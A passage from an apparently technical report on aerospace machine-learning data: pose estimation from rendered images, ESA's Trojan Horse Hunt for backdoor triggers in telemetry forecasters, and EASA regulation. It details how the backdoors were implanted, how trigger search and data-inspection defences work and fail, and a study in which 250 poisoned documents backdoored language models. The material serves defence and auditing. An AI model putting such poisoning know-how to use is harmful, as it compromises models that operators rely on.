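The orientation error is an angle in radians (one radian is about 57°). The pose score is the sum of the two errors, averaged over all the images, so lower is better. If a satellite is eight metres away and the estimate is wrong by 20 centimetres and 3°, the score is 0.025 + 0.052 = 0.077.

The laboratory labels contain small errors, so the organisers count very small pose errors as zero. The limits are 2.173 millimetres per metre of distance for position and 0.169° for orientation. ESA's *Pose Estimation 2021* (2021) counts each error as zero if it is below its own limit. Park, Märtens and colleagues instead set the score to zero only if both errors are below their limits. The two rules can give scores that differ by up to 0.003 for an image, while the best two teams on sunlamp finished 0.0023 apart. Changing the rule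 would have moved both teams' scores in the same direction, so it probably didn't decide the winner.

The formula uses the absolute value of q̂ · q because a quaternion and its negative describe the same orientation. This ambiguity can also make training labels inconsistent. Dolgov (2026), in *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, trained a first model on 4,000 rendered images whose labels were all correct, but similar orientations sometimes had labels with opposite signs. After 50 passes through the data, the model's training error was 0.892, compared with 1.0 for always predicting the average. Converting the labels to a single sign convention reduced the error to 0.285.

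### The loss from rendered to real images

The same three teams ranked highest on both sets of photographs. The table combines ESA's (2022) final lightbox ranking with its sunlamp ranking. Each cell gives the average position error as a share of the distance, the average orientation error and the score.

| Team | Lightbox | Sunlamp |
|---|---|---|
| TangoUnchained | 1.8%, 3.2°, 0.073 | 1.5%, 4.3°, 0.090 |
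| VPU | 2.2%, 4.6°, 0.101 | 1.2%, 2.8°, 0.061 |
| lava1302 | 4.8%, 6.7°, 0.165 | 1.1%, 2.7°, 0.059 |

Most of the 36 teams did much worse. Dolgov calculates that guessing orientations at random gives an average error of about 126°, and 11 teams had errors within 5° of that on lightbox.

The competition didn't rank teams on rendered images, so these results don't show how much accuracy the models lost. Park, Märtens and colleagues measured the loss by training three existing networks only on rendered images. These are their average orientation errors:

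| Network | Rendered | Lightbox | Sunlamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPN | 7.8° | 65.1° | 93.0° |
| KRN | 3.7° | 44.5° | 81.0° |
| HigherHRNet | 1.5° | 34.7° | 47.8° |

The researchers point out that HigherHRNet lost the least accuracy when measured in degrees. However, its error on lightbox was 23 times its error on rendered images, compared with 12 times for KRN and 8 times for SPN. This ratio rises as a network's error on rendered images falls, so a high ratio does not necessarily mean poor performance on real images. Dolgov reports such ratios for an earlier competition, held in 2019 and ranked on rendered images, in which the top ten entries scored between 2.7 and 40 times worse on real photographs. The winner had the highest ratio, but its score on the real photographs was the third best of the ten. Mission planners should therefore look at the error on real images first.

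Part of the loss comes from the renderer. Dolgov explains that the renderer uses a quick formula for how light reflects from foil and metal, so its images lack the bright reflections and hard shadows in the photographs. It also doesn't reproduce overexposure, which happens in the camera's sensor.

### Methods that narrowed the gap

HigherHRNet and KRN look for 11 known points on the satellite, such as corners and antennas, and a geometric calculation then finds the pose that would put those points in those places in the image. HigherHRNet marks the likely places for each point on a map of the image, while KRN predicts the coordinates directly. HigherHRNet's method seems to lose less accuracy when the images change from rendered to real.

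Park, Märtens and colleagues then tried to improve KRN. In one experiment, they gave half the training images random textures so that the network would rely less on surface appearance. In another, they used adversarial training: they trained a second network to distinguish rendered images from laboratory ones, and trained KRN to prevent this. This method requires laboratory photographs but not their labels. For comparison, they also trained KRN on labelled laboratory photographs.

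| Training of KRN | Lightbox | Sunlamp |
|---|---|---|
| Rendered images only | 44.5° | 81.0° |
| Random textures | 36.1° | 62.9° |
| Adversarial training | 33.6° | 65.4° |
| Labelled photographs from the same set | 6.2° | 5.3° |

The last row shows that the photographs contain enough information for a fairly accurate estimate, so the problem was what KRN had learned from the rendered images.

According to Park and D'Amico's *Bridging the Domain Gap for Flight-Ready Spaceborne Vision* (2024), both competition winners used adversarial training. The sunlamp winner, lava1302, also trained its model on pseudo-labels, which are labels the model itself had assigned to the test photographs. The VPU team did the same and describes its method in *Spacecraft Pose Estimation Based on Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022).

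All these methods used the unlabelled test photographs for training. The rules allowed this, but ESA notes that a mission's developers would not normally have such images before launch. The winning scores therefore show what is possible once a spacecraft has collected many images of its target, but not how well a model would do on arrival.

Models trained only on rendered images are a fairer guide to how well such training carries over to real ones. *Robust Multi-Task Learning and Online Refinement for Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (2022) describes SPNv2, which was trained on heavily altered rendered images and would have come third on lightbox and sixth on sunlamp. Park and D'Amico report that its successor, SPNv3, would have won on lightbox, but they used the laboratory photographs to compare design options. The photographs influenced the choice of model even though they weren't in the training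 set, so a lineage record should list them as data used in development.

### Recent results and false confidence

Results since then vary widely. *FastPose-ViT* (2025) describes a network for real-time use that estimates the pose without a separate geometric calculation. Its best version had average orientation errors of 12.3° on lightbox and 18.3° on sunlamp, much larger than those of the competition winners. *Vision Foundation Models with Synthetic-Only Training for Monocular Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (2026) also excludes real images from training, and cautions that the top competition entrants all trained on some.

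Dolgov used a simple network to study which improvements carry over to real photographs. When he trained only its final layers, using more rendered images and more detailed image features reduced the error on rendered images from 95° to 59°, but the sunlamp error fell by only 3°. When he also retrained part of the network that extracts image features, the errors were 18° on rendered images, 67° on lightbox and 88° on sunlamp. He then varied the brightness of the training images and added artificial glare, blur and noise to prepare this network for harsh sunlight. The lightbox error fell by about 10°, but any change in the sunlamp error was no larger than the variation between repeated training runs.

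He also tested whether operators could use the network's uncertainty estimates to detect wrong poses. He set a margin of error that included the true orientation for 90% of rendered images kept out of training. The same margin included it for only 21–38% of lightbox images and 9–15% of sunlamp images, so an operator who relied on it would trust many wrong poses.

*Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) proposes setting the margin with rendered images that software has altered to look like real ones. When the margin was set with unaltered rendered images, up to 43.5% of test images were silent failures, meaning the model's range of possible poses excluded the true one. Using the altered images reduced this to at most 3.3%. The method doesn't need labelled real images, but it presumably needs some unlabelled ones so that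 the software can match their appearance.

### What laboratory images can stand in for

In a laboratory, a real camera photographs a solid object under strong light, so the images contain glare, hard shadows and overexposure that a renderer may not reproduce. The images also have accurate labels, which photographs from orbit usually lack. Developers can use thousands of them to test whether a model fails under these conditions and whether a change to the training helps.

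Park, Märtens and colleagues also tested KRN on 25 photographs that PRISMA took of the real Tango in orbit. When trained only on rendered images, KRN had an average orientation error of 86° on these photographs, close to its 81° on sunlamp. Its scores on flight and laboratory images had similar distributions over five training runs, and the researchers conclude that laboratory images are a workable substitute for flight images.

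Training with random textures reduced the orientation error on the flight images to 21°, compared with 36° on lightbox and 63° on sunlamp. The position error rose from 2.6 to 4.1 metres on the flight images, although it fell on both laboratory sets. The laboratory results therefore correctly indicated that orientation would improve in flight, but not by how much, and wrongly indicated that position would improve too. With only 25 flight images, each counts for 4% of the result, so a few unusual ones could explain the difference.

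Laboratory images can't stand in for several other conditions:

- The model of Tango has solar cells printed on vinyl and imitation insulation. Park and D'Amico acknowledge that its materials and surfaces differ from the real satellite's.
- Space gradually damages both the target and the camera, in ways that are hard to reproduce before a mission.
- No lighting setup combines the lamp with the light boxes, although the Sun and the Earth can light a satellite at the same time.
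- SPEED+ contains separate images of one satellite at up to ten metres. It can't show how a model would perform on other satellites, from farther away or during a continuous approach. (A related dataset, SHIRT, has image sequences of an approach.)

### A lineage record for rendered images

Nobody can trace a rendered image back to a sensor, so its lineage record has to describe the simulator.

| Entry | What to record | What a mistake or gap can cause |
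|---|---|---|
| Geometry | The satellite's 3D model, its version and any simplifications | Antennas or edges in the wrong place |
| Materials | How each surface reflects light, and the formula that calculates it | Foil that looks like dull paint |
| Camera | Focal length, pixel size, lens distortion, exposure and noise | A satellite that looks too near or too far |
| Lighting | Direction and strength of sunlight and earthlight | Missing shadows or glare |
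| Random seed | The starting number for the program's random choices, such as backgrounds and noise | Images that nobody can recreate exactly |
| Software version | The renderer, its graphics libraries and the editing scripts | Different images from the same settings |
| Real measurements | Camera calibration, material samples, flight photographs and how well the simulator matched them | An error in the simulator that nobody notices |

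SPEED+ comes with a file that documents its camera well, but it lacks some of the labels needed to train a model to find the satellite in an image. *How Important are Data Augmentations to Close the Domain Gap* (2024) describes how one group of researchers constructed a rough outline of the satellite, Tango, by inspection and used it to calculate a label for every training image. The researchers themselves call the outline faulty, and any error in it affects all those labels.

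The provenance record also needs to list simplifications in the rendered images. *NeRF-based Spacecraft Reconstruction from Monocular Imagery* (2026) points out that the rendered images in SHIRT use a simplified 3D model that lacks the texture of the satellite's insulation. A developer who knew this could add texture to the training images. *CAD-Free Learning of Spacecraft Pose Estimators via NeRF-Based Augmentations* (2026) proposes a way to train without a 3D model of the target, in which case the record would have to list the images used in place of the model.

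The last entry in the table should include the results of each comparison with reality, because a comparison may test very little. *Satellite Pose Estimation Challenge* (2019), which covers the earlier competition, compares how many pixels of each brightness appear in a flight photograph and in rendered images. This can show that a renderer makes everything too bright, but not whether the shadows are in the right places, because moving the pixels around wouldn't change the counts.

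### One wrong focal length

A mistake in a single simulator setting affects every image made with it. The lens on the SPEED+ camera has a nominal focal length of 17 millimetres, but calibration gave 17.513. Suppose somebody enters 17 in the renderer. The camera value f, from the earlier formula for a runway's width in pixels, is the focal length divided by the width of a pixel on the sensor, here 0.00586 millimetres. The renderer therefore uses 2,901 for f instead of 2,989. An object one metre wide at ten metres covers 290 pixels in the rendered images but 299 in real ones. A model that learned from the rendered images to estimate distance by size would place the real object at 9.71 metres.

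This error of 2.9% is larger than the lightbox winner's average position error of 1.8%. Rendering more images wouldn't reduce it, because they would all be wrong in the same direction. The validation score wouldn't reveal it, because the validation images come from the same renderer. A range check would also miss it, since 17 is the nominal value for the lens. As with the wear equation for simulated engines, an attacker could introduce the same error by changing one number, and the hash of every image would still match the manifest.

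A method that finds known points in the image and then calculates the pose with the correct focal length would avoid most of the error, but it would make the same mistake if it took the focal length from the same wrong file. The developers could find the error by photographing an object of known size at a measured distance. With a lineage record, they could then identify every image and model that depended on the wrong value.

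### Choosing images after launch

Once a spacecraft reaches its target, it can collect the real images that were unavailable on the ground, but it usually can't send them all back, and people can't label them all. *Data Lifecycle Management in Evolving Input Distributions for Learning-based Aerospace Applications* (Banerjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) lists the limits for small satellites: little storage, short and irregular radio contact, expensive labelling and weak onboard computers. Operators also need to test each new version of a model, so they have to retrain it in batches.

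Choosing the images the model is most uncertain about can waste much of the effort on near-duplicates. Banerjee and colleagues therefore developed DS-SCOD, a method that also selects for variety. It represents each image by a list of numbers that describes how small changes in the model's parameters would affect its output for that image. Larger numbers indicate greater uncertainty, and images with similar lists would teach the model similar things.

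Suppose images A and B both show the Earth in the background and have the list (3, 0), while image C shows a lens flare and has the list (0, 2). The operators can label only two images. A and B are the most uncertain, but labeling only them would teach the model nothing about lens flare. DS-SCOD chooses images and weights so that the weighted sum of the chosen images' lists is as close as possible to the sum of all three lists, (6, 2). Giving A a weight of 2 and C a weight of 1 produces exactly that sum, so it selects A and C.

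The researchers tested this on simulated images of a model spacecraft. They trained a pose estimator on 300 images with only black space behind the target, then showed it 100 batches of 20 images, some with the Earth or a lens flare in view and with a growing number of faulty pixels. After each batch, they retrained the model on the images the method selected. With only half the images labelled, DS-SCOD performed about as well as labelling all of them. It also did better than choosing images at random or by uncertainty alone.

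Labeling half of the 2,000 images still takes 1,000 labels, more than three times the number in the original training set. Because the images were simulated, the researchers could look up each true pose without delay. Their test also didn't include the change from simulated to real images. The results support the selection method, but they don't show that retraining would work as well in orbit.

Training the model on board in orbit requires labels, and Park and D'Amico have proposed taking them from the navigation filter, which tracks the target's pose by combining successive camera estimates. These labels would partly depend on the model's own output. The filter would have to converge on an accurate pose before training starts, or the model would learn the filter's errors.

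Selecting images by uncertainty can also miss those on which the model is wrong but confident, as Dolgov's often was, and these images may never reach the ground. Banerjee and colleagues measure uncertainty differently, so their method may miss fewer of them, but operators should still downlink a few randomly chosen images. The lineage record should include which model version selected each image and why, how the image got its label, and how many images the spacecraft deleted.

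DS-SCOD also tends to select unusual images that a poisoning filter would remove, so an attacker's images may be more likely to enter the training set if they look unusual. A person should review the selected images before retraining, and operators should test each new model before sending it to the spacecraft, because an update could contain a backdoor.

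## ESA's competition to find backdoors in telemetry forecasting models

Tests on ordinary data won't reveal a backdoor in a model, so operators who receive an updated model need another way to check for one. From May to August 2025, ESA ran a public competition, the Trojan Horse Hunt, in which participants tried to work out hidden triggers from the models themselves. Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models*.

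ESA's operations centre is developing models that forecast telemetry, for example to predict power consumption or warn early of a fault. Engineers have to update these models regularly with recent data. An attacker could poison an update by sending false signals, altering data on its way to the operators or changing files on a server. The auditor who checks the updated model may never see the data used for the update, because a subcontractor or the spacecraft itself performed it.

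Like an auditor, participants received a clean model, the clean data it was trained on and 45 updated models, and had to reconstruct the trigger in each updated model. An engineer who can see the trigger can judge whether it looks like an attack. Knowing only that a model reacts oddly is less useful, because an unfamiliar manoeuvre or a new sequence of commands in the training data can also cause odd reactions.

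### A model that repeats the trigger

The organisers used three channels from Mission1 in ESA-ADB, the telemetry benchmark described earlier. They averaged the readings over ten-minute intervals, which gave 736,417 time points.

The forecasting model, N-HiTS, is a candidate for operational use at ESA. Its input, called the context, is the latest 400 points of all three channels, and it forecasts the next 400. Each span covers about 67 hours. The model's 16 blocks form four groups that process the signal at different sampling rates, coarser for slow trends and finer for quick changes. It has 12.7 million parameters.

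Each trigger is a pattern 75 points long (12.5 hours) that the attacker adds to one or more channels. Let X be a context without a trigger, T the trigger, f_c the clean model and f_p the poisoned one. Then

f_p(X) ≈ f_c(X)

f_p(X + T) ≈ f_c(X) + T

The two models make almost the same forecast unless the trigger is present, in which case the poisoned model adds a copy of the trigger to the normal forecast. For example, if the normal forecast for three consecutive points is 0.50, 0.52 and 0.51, and the trigger at those points is 0, 0.05 and 0, the poisoned model forecasts 0.50, 0.57 and 0.51.

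An attacker who knows what a particular event looks like in the telemetry could use a backdoor to make the model predict that the event will happen again. Kotowski and colleagues warn that in the worst case, the spacecraft could repeatedly enter safe mode, in which it shuts down everything but essential functions. That would require a person or a program to act on the false forecasts. In a milder case, the forecasts would confuse the controllers.

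To create the backdoors, the organisers took the last tenth of the data and divided it into three equal parts. They left the first part clean and added the trigger to the second part every 400 points. That spacing equals the length of the context, so whenever the context contained a trigger, the correct forecast contained the same trigger at the same place. They updated the clean model on the first two parts and used the third, which also contained triggers, to check that the backdoor worked.

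The poisoned part was 3.3% of the original data but half of the data used for the update. It contained about 61 copies of the trigger, which altered roughly 4,600 time points, or 0.6% of the original data.

The organisers usually stopped each update as soon as the model reproduced the trigger well enough, to keep it otherwise close to the clean model. They discarded some triggers because the model reacted too weakly or not at all. One of the 45 models, number 37, was a control that they updated with clean data only, so the correct answer for it was a trigger of zero everywhere.

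### Measuring the error

A reconstructed trigger consists of 75 values for each of three channels, or 225 in total. If y is the true trigger and ŷ the reconstruction, the error is

error = (1/225) × Σ min(|yᵢ − ŷᵢ| ÷ R, 1)

where R is the distance between the trigger's highest and lowest values, with zero counted as one of the values. Dividing by R makes large and small triggers comparable, and the limit of 1 prevents a few wild values from dominating the result. The final score is the average error over 30 of the models. The other 15 provided a public score during the competition.

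An answer can have a small error without containing any information about the trigger. Suppose the true trigger jumps between −0.05 and 0.05 in one channel and is zero in the other two, so R is 0.10. An answer of all zeros is wrong by 0.05 at 75 points, each of which counts as 0.05 ÷ 0.10 = 0.5, and exactly right at the other 150. Its error is 37.5 ÷ 225 = 0.167. Over the 30 models, the all-zero answer had an average error of 0.17306, so a score needs to be well below that to be meaningful.

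For the control, the organisers set R to one billionth, so almost any nonzero value counts as a full error. A false trigger in one channel would raise that model's error to 0.33 and add 0.011 to the final score.

### The organisers' baseline search

The organisers provided a simple starting method that they had adapted from Neural Cleanse, which searches for the smallest change that makes an image classifier assign images to a chosen class.

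1. The program adds short spikes to each channel and keeps only the channels in which the forecast reacts noticeably.
2. For each of these channels, it starts with a trigger of zero and adjusts it over 200 rounds to make a quantity called the loss as low as possible.
3. It takes the candidate from the best round and smooths it.

The loss is

loss = −1.5 × D + 2 × M − 0.5 × S

where D is how much the candidate changes the forecast, M is the difference between the forecast and the context with the candidate added, and S is the size of the candidate. The program therefore looks for a pattern that has a strong effect and reappears in the forecast. The last term discourages it from settling on an empty trigger.

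The baseline's error was 0.15039, only 13% lower than the all-zero answer's. One reason may be that M compares the forecast with the whole context, so it includes ordinary differences between one stretch of telemetry and the next that are unrelated to the trigger.

### How the winner found the triggers

The winner, Ambros Marzetta of the Swiss company Swisscom, compared the candidate with the change it caused in the forecast. His method ranks candidates by

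score = A ÷ (B^1.3 + 0.0001)

where A is the size of that change and B is how far it is from an exact copy of the candidate. Suppose two candidates both have a size of 1. The first causes a change of 0.9 that differs from an exact copy by 0.2, so it scores 7.3. The second causes a change of 0.1 that differs by 0.95, so it scores 0.11. An empty candidate is copied perfectly but changes nothing, so it scores zero.

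The search has five steps:

1. Try 35 simple shapes, such as oscillations, steps and square waves, in different combinations of channels and at five positions in the context. Keep the best one.
2. Make small changes to it, such as stretching, shifting or tilting, and keep those that improve the score.
3. Refine all the values with gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that improves the score. This step places the candidate at many random positions in the clean data.
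4. Replace the candidate with the change it causes in the forecast, and repeat.
5. Set a channel to zero if all its values are below 0.005.

The fourth step replaces the candidate trigger with the model's output. It works because the poisoned model outputs a copy of the true trigger when given it, so the true trigger stays unchanged. Whether a slightly wrong candidate moves closer to the true trigger depends on the model. Suppose the true value at one point is 0.05, the candidate's value is 0.03, and each replacement reduces the error to 40% of what it was. The candidate's value becomes 0.042, then 0.0468, then 0.0487. If each replacement instead multiplied the error by 1.5, the value would move away, to 0.02 and then 0.005. The earlier steps therefore have to get close enough to the true trigger for the fourth to help.

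None of these formulas uses the clean model. Kotowski and colleagues expected some of the best entries to compare the parameters of the clean and poisoned models, but none of the seven leading methods they describe does so. The researchers don't know whether nobody tried this or it worked badly.

### Results

The competition attracted 217 teams. The table shows the two best entries and the two reference answers, with the computing time for all 45 models.

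| Method | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.17306 | None |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.15039 | 42 minutes |
| ESA Sports, second place | 0.05131 | 1 hour 2 minutes |
| AmbrosM (Marzetta), first place | 0.04428 | 13 hours 7 minutes |

Only half the teams did better than the all-zero answer, and 34% beat the baseline, many of them by copying a method that another participant had published. The winner's error was about a quarter of the all-zero error, and most of its reconstructions closely resembled the true triggers. The second-place team, from the Indian Institute of Technology Patna, started with 100 candidate triggers and repeatedly combined and altered the best ones. Its error was 16% higher than the winner's, but its method needed less than a twelfth of the computing time, which could matter more to an operator with many models to check.

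The winner's method relied partly on guessing simple shapes, but it also accurately reconstructed trigger 19, a random, rapid oscillation that nobody could have guessed. The second-place team reconstructed it less accurately because its program smoothed the result.

Some of the remaining error may not matter to an auditor. Trigger 20 was a short burst of waves, and the model also reacted to slightly shifted versions of it. A reconstruction that has the right shape but is slightly shifted loses points, though an engineer could still use it to recognise the attack.

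### What a real auditor would not know

The organisers told participants that each trigger was 75 points long and that the model would repeat it in the forecast, which a real attacker would not reveal. The winner's method takes about 17 minutes per model, or about 56 hours if repeated for every trigger length from 10 to 200 points.

The repetition is an even more important clue, because both formulas score candidates higher if they reappear in the forecast. If the trigger were a brief rise in temperature and the response a false drop in voltage, the true trigger would score badly. Kotowski and colleagues acknowledge that such methods scale poorly to unknown trigger lengths, delayed responses and more complicated links between trigger and response.

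Having more channels would also make the search harder. Three channels allow only seven combinations, while the 76 channels of Mission1 allow 2,850 pairs alone. Testing each channel separately with spikes narrows the search, but it could miss a trigger that works only when two channels change together.

Participants could submit up to three answers a day and see their average error on the 15 public models, which is feedback an auditor wouldn't get. The triggers mostly had simple shapes, each model had at most one, and the organisers had removed those that produced only a weak reaction.

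The competition provides little evidence about false alarms. On the control, 170 teams had no error, but an all-zero answer also had none. The second-place team set its answer to zero by hand after its search repeatedly failed to settle on a result. Showing that a method raises false alarms on fewer than 5% of clean models would take about 60 controls without a false alarm, by the rule of three.

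### Inspecting the training data instead

An auditor who has the update data can look for poisoned examples directly. Two well-known methods, both from 2018, use the internal values that a trained network computes for each example.

Activation clustering was designed for classifiers. Suppose an attacker has added a trigger to some warning flights in the valve dataset and labelled them "normal". The trained network uses pressure readings to classify healthy flights as normal but uses the trigger to classify the poisoned ones, so its internal values, or activations, differ between the two groups. The auditor collects the activations for all flights labelled "normal" and uses a program to divide them into two clusters. A small, clearly separate cluster is suspicious, although a rare genuine fault can also produce one.

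Telemetry forecasts have no labels to group by. Each forecast in the competition consists of 1,200 numbers, and no two are likely to be identical. *TimeGuard* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes detectors that rely on labels as unsuitable for forecasting.

The other method, spectral signatures, looks for the direction in which the internal values vary most and flags the examples that lie farthest along it. The original version treats each label separately, but the method can also treat all the examples as one group. Suppose the network computes two internal values for each of five examples, four clean and one poisoned:

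| Example | Strong trigger | Weak trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean 1 | (−1, 1) | (−0.25, 1) |
| Clean 2 | (−1, −1) | (−0.25, −1) |
| Clean 3 | (−1, 1) | (−0.25, 1) |
| Clean 4 | (−1, −1) | (−0.25, −1) |
| Poisoned | (4, 0) | (1, 0) |

The average is (0, 0) in both cases. With the strong trigger, the squares of the first value add up to 20 and those of the second to 4. The examples vary most in the first value, so the method scores each one by the square of that value. The poisoned example scores 4² = 16, and each clean one scores 1. With the weak trigger, the sums are 1.25 and 4, so the method uses the second value instead. Each clean example again scores 1, but the poisoned one scores 0 and is ranked the least suspicious.

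Something similar seems to happen in forecasting. Nguyen and colleagues tested 13 defences, including spectral signatures, after poisoning 3% of the time points in 30% of the channels. On road traffic data, they measured how far the forecasts after a trigger were from the attacker's target, so a larger error means a better defence. For BackTime, an attack that generates a different trigger for each input, this error was 14.2 without a defence and 15.2 with spectral signatures. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the untouched channels dominate the model's internal values and dilute the signal from the poisoned ones.

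Their own defence, TimeGuard, scores each channel separately and trains only on the stretches it rates as reliable. It starts with two tests. One trains a second network to reconstruct the past from the future, which tends to be harder for poisoned stretches because the attacker designed the pattern to work only forwards. The other favours stretches that don't closely resemble others, since poisoned ones tend to be alike. TimeGuard raised the error to 39.3. When the researchers scored all the channels together instead, the error fell to 14.9, which supports their explanation.

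However, TimeGuard's advantage is not consistent. On an electricity dataset, it raised the error for the same attack only from 0.81 to 1.44, about as much as an older defence that needs trusted clean data. The main tests also didn't use spacecraft telemetry. TimeGuard's preference for unusual stretches could make it less effective on such data, because clean telemetry from a satellite that repeats the same orbit also contains many similar stretches.

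| Method | What the auditor needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger reconstruction | The updated model and some clean data | The search relies on assumptions about the trigger's length and effect |
| Activation clustering | The training data, its labels and a model trained on it | Forecasts have no labels |
| Spectral signatures | The training data and a model trained on it | A trigger in a few channels may have too little effect on the internal values |

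A separate copy of the original recordings would be more useful than any of these methods. Kotowski and colleagues point out that their triggers are hard to spot in the poisoned data by eye or with simple statistics. But if the ground station had kept its own signed copy, the auditor could subtract it from the poisoned data and see every trigger. This wouldn't work if the attacker had sent false signals to the ground station before the copy was made.

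### Why a percentage limit is unsafe

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a backdoor in a language model needs a certain share of the training data in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Developers who assume it does might accept a dataset if suspicious examples stay below that share. The researchers trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. Some of the documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

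The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. It didn't work with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

If a developer allowed suspicious documents to make up 0.001% of a model's training text, the smallest model's data could include about 71 poisoned documents of average length, too few for the attack. The largest model's data could include about 1,550, six times as many as the attacker needs.

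The researchers found a similar pattern when they updated existing models, which is closer to the situation in ESA's competition. Even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the number of poisoned examples still mattered most. However, they tested only a few simple backdoors, and in one experiment further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

The figure of 250 may not apply to telemetry. An unusual phrase hardly ever occurs in clean text, so the model doesn't learn from that text to ignore it. But a smooth rise in temperature may occur many times in clean telemetry, followed each time by normal readings, so more clean data could weaken a backdoor in a telemetry model.

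In telemetry, it is also unclear whether to count copies of the trigger or the training examples that contain them. One 75-point trigger fits entirely within 326 different contexts of 400 points. If training uses all of them, the 61 copies in the competition provide almost 20,000 poisoned examples. Yet the organisers failed to implant some of their triggers properly even with half the update data poisoned, so the number an attacker needs probably depends on the trigger's shape as well. Developers could estimate this number for their own model by adding more and more test triggers to a copy of the data until the backdoor starts to work.

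### How serious is the threat?

Kotowski and colleagues confirm that ESA's catalogue of nine common AI security risks includes data poisoning and backdoors. ESA restricts the full catalogue to registered users from its member states, but its public *Graphical Introduction to AI Security Risks for Space Applications* (2025) describes each risk with possible countermeasures and links it to existing standards.

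SPARTA, a list of attack techniques against spacecraft by the US Aerospace Corporation, also includes poisoned training data and false sensor signals. Weber and Franke (2024), in *Space-Domain AI Applications need Rigorous Security Risk Analysis*, found that it otherwise contained little about attacks specific to AI, and that ESA's comparable list, SPACE-SHIELD, contained no such attacks at the time. These lists help engineers check for kinds of attack they have overlooked, but they don't show how likely each is.

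Weber and Franke consider a compromised insider the most likely source of poisoned mission data, because recruiting someone with access is easier than breaking in. Signatures alone offer limited protection against an insider.

Shigol, Peled and colleagues (2026) try to put numbers on the danger in *Risk Assessment for ML-Based Applications in Satellite Systems*. They take five uses of machine learning, each from one published study, and describe them through a questionnaire that a language model helps to conduct. A program then combines the answers with success rates from earlier research on attacks and calculates a risk score for each attack. The researchers added weights for how easily an attacker can reach the model:

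| Factor | Weights |
|---|---|
| Location of the model | User equipment 1.0, ground 0.7, payload 0.4, the satellite's main systems 0.1 |
| Orbit | Low 1.0, medium 0.8, geostationary 0.7 |
| Owner | Private or research 0.8, commercial 0.5, government 0.2 |

Poisoning ranked among the top five attacks for all five uses. Shigol and colleagues conclude that it is the threat that recurs most often. They recommend verifying data sources, checking data before retraining, and keeping old model versions to revert to.

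The recommendations are sensible, but the scores are weak evidence. The researchers chose the weights by judgement and say they are not measured probabilities. They tried other weights and found that attacks such as poisoning still ranked highest. This check offers limited reassurance, because changing a weight can't alter the order of attacks on a satellite if it affects all their scores equally.

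The results for telemetry are also inconsistent. The summary describes telemetry-based fault detection as especially vulnerable, but fault detection's average score for poisoning was 6.73, compared with 9.35 for a system that controls a satellite's radio beams. A separate table lists backdoors as having little or no relevance to telemetry analysis. These scores are not a reliable way for an operator to decide which of its models to protect.

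Neither Shigol and colleagues nor Kotowski and colleagues cite a confirmed case of poisoning in a model used operationally on an aircraft or spacecraft, or in its ground systems. The real cases that NIST documents, described earlier, don't include one either. The closest example that Weber and Franke mention is Firefly, a demonstration in which researchers used false sensor data to mislead automatic forest-fire detection. That attack changes the input to a trained model rather than its training data.

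The lack of known cases may mean that nobody has tried to plant a backdoor, since few such models are in use and most are used only to advise people. Backdoors may also exist undetected. Few operators are likely to have searched their models for triggers, because the methods for doing so in telemetry forecasting are so new, and operators may keep incidents secret.

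## What aviation and space authorities ask of training data

Aviation and space authorities have published many documents about machine learning, but few of their requirements for training data are binding. In Europe, the main attempt to change this is a proposal EASA published in November 2025. Until EASA finishes that work, anyone who adds data to a safety-related model must satisfy general safety and security rules, and can use drafts and handbooks for guidance on what those rules don't cover.

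### How the EU AI Act reaches aviation

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems in Chapter III, Section 2. These requirements don't apply directly to aircraft, but Article 108 of the Act amended the Basic Regulation, the EU's main aviation law, to bring them into aviation rulemaking. The European Commission must now take them into account when it adopts aviation rules for AI that serves as a safety component, for example in airworthiness or air traffic management.

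In Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 matter most for training data. Article 10 requires data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. It also covers the data's origin, labelling and cleaning. Article 15 names data poisoning and requires developers to take measures against it "where appropriate".

Article 10 also requires developers to look for biases that could affect health and safety, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. Retraining a fault detector on flights that an earlier version labelled carries this risk of bias from feedback. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* connects the Article 10 requirement with EASA's own objective on unfair bias.

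The Council of the EU said most of the Act's high-risk provisions would apply from 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission's original proposal would also have amended the Basic Regulation, as shown by its full title in Riigikantselei's *Euroopa Komisjoni digiõiguse lihtsustamise Omnibus pakett*, an Estonian government document. The new dates matter less to an aircraft manufacturer than the date the aviation rules take effect.

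### EASA's two-step proposal

EASA published its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. According to its full title, given in the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), the notice contains detailed specifications, acceptable means of compliance and guidance material. An acceptable means of compliance describes one way to satisfy a rule, and an applicant can propose another.

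The proposal covers models that learn from labelled or unlabelled data. It applies to AI that assists people (Level 1 in EASA's scheme) and to AI that works with them and acts under their oversight (Level 2). In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the regulatory team of CAE, a pilot-training company, describes the proposed requirements as high-level and not tied to any particular technology.

Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to link the high-level requirements to the rules for each part of aviation. The terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend, including those for airworthiness, maintenance, pilot licensing and air traffic management. In a paper for an Asia-Pacific conference in September 2026, EASA (2026) lists the first proposal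 among its recent work but not the second. Until EASA and the Commission complete the second step, the specifications will probably have little legal force of their own.

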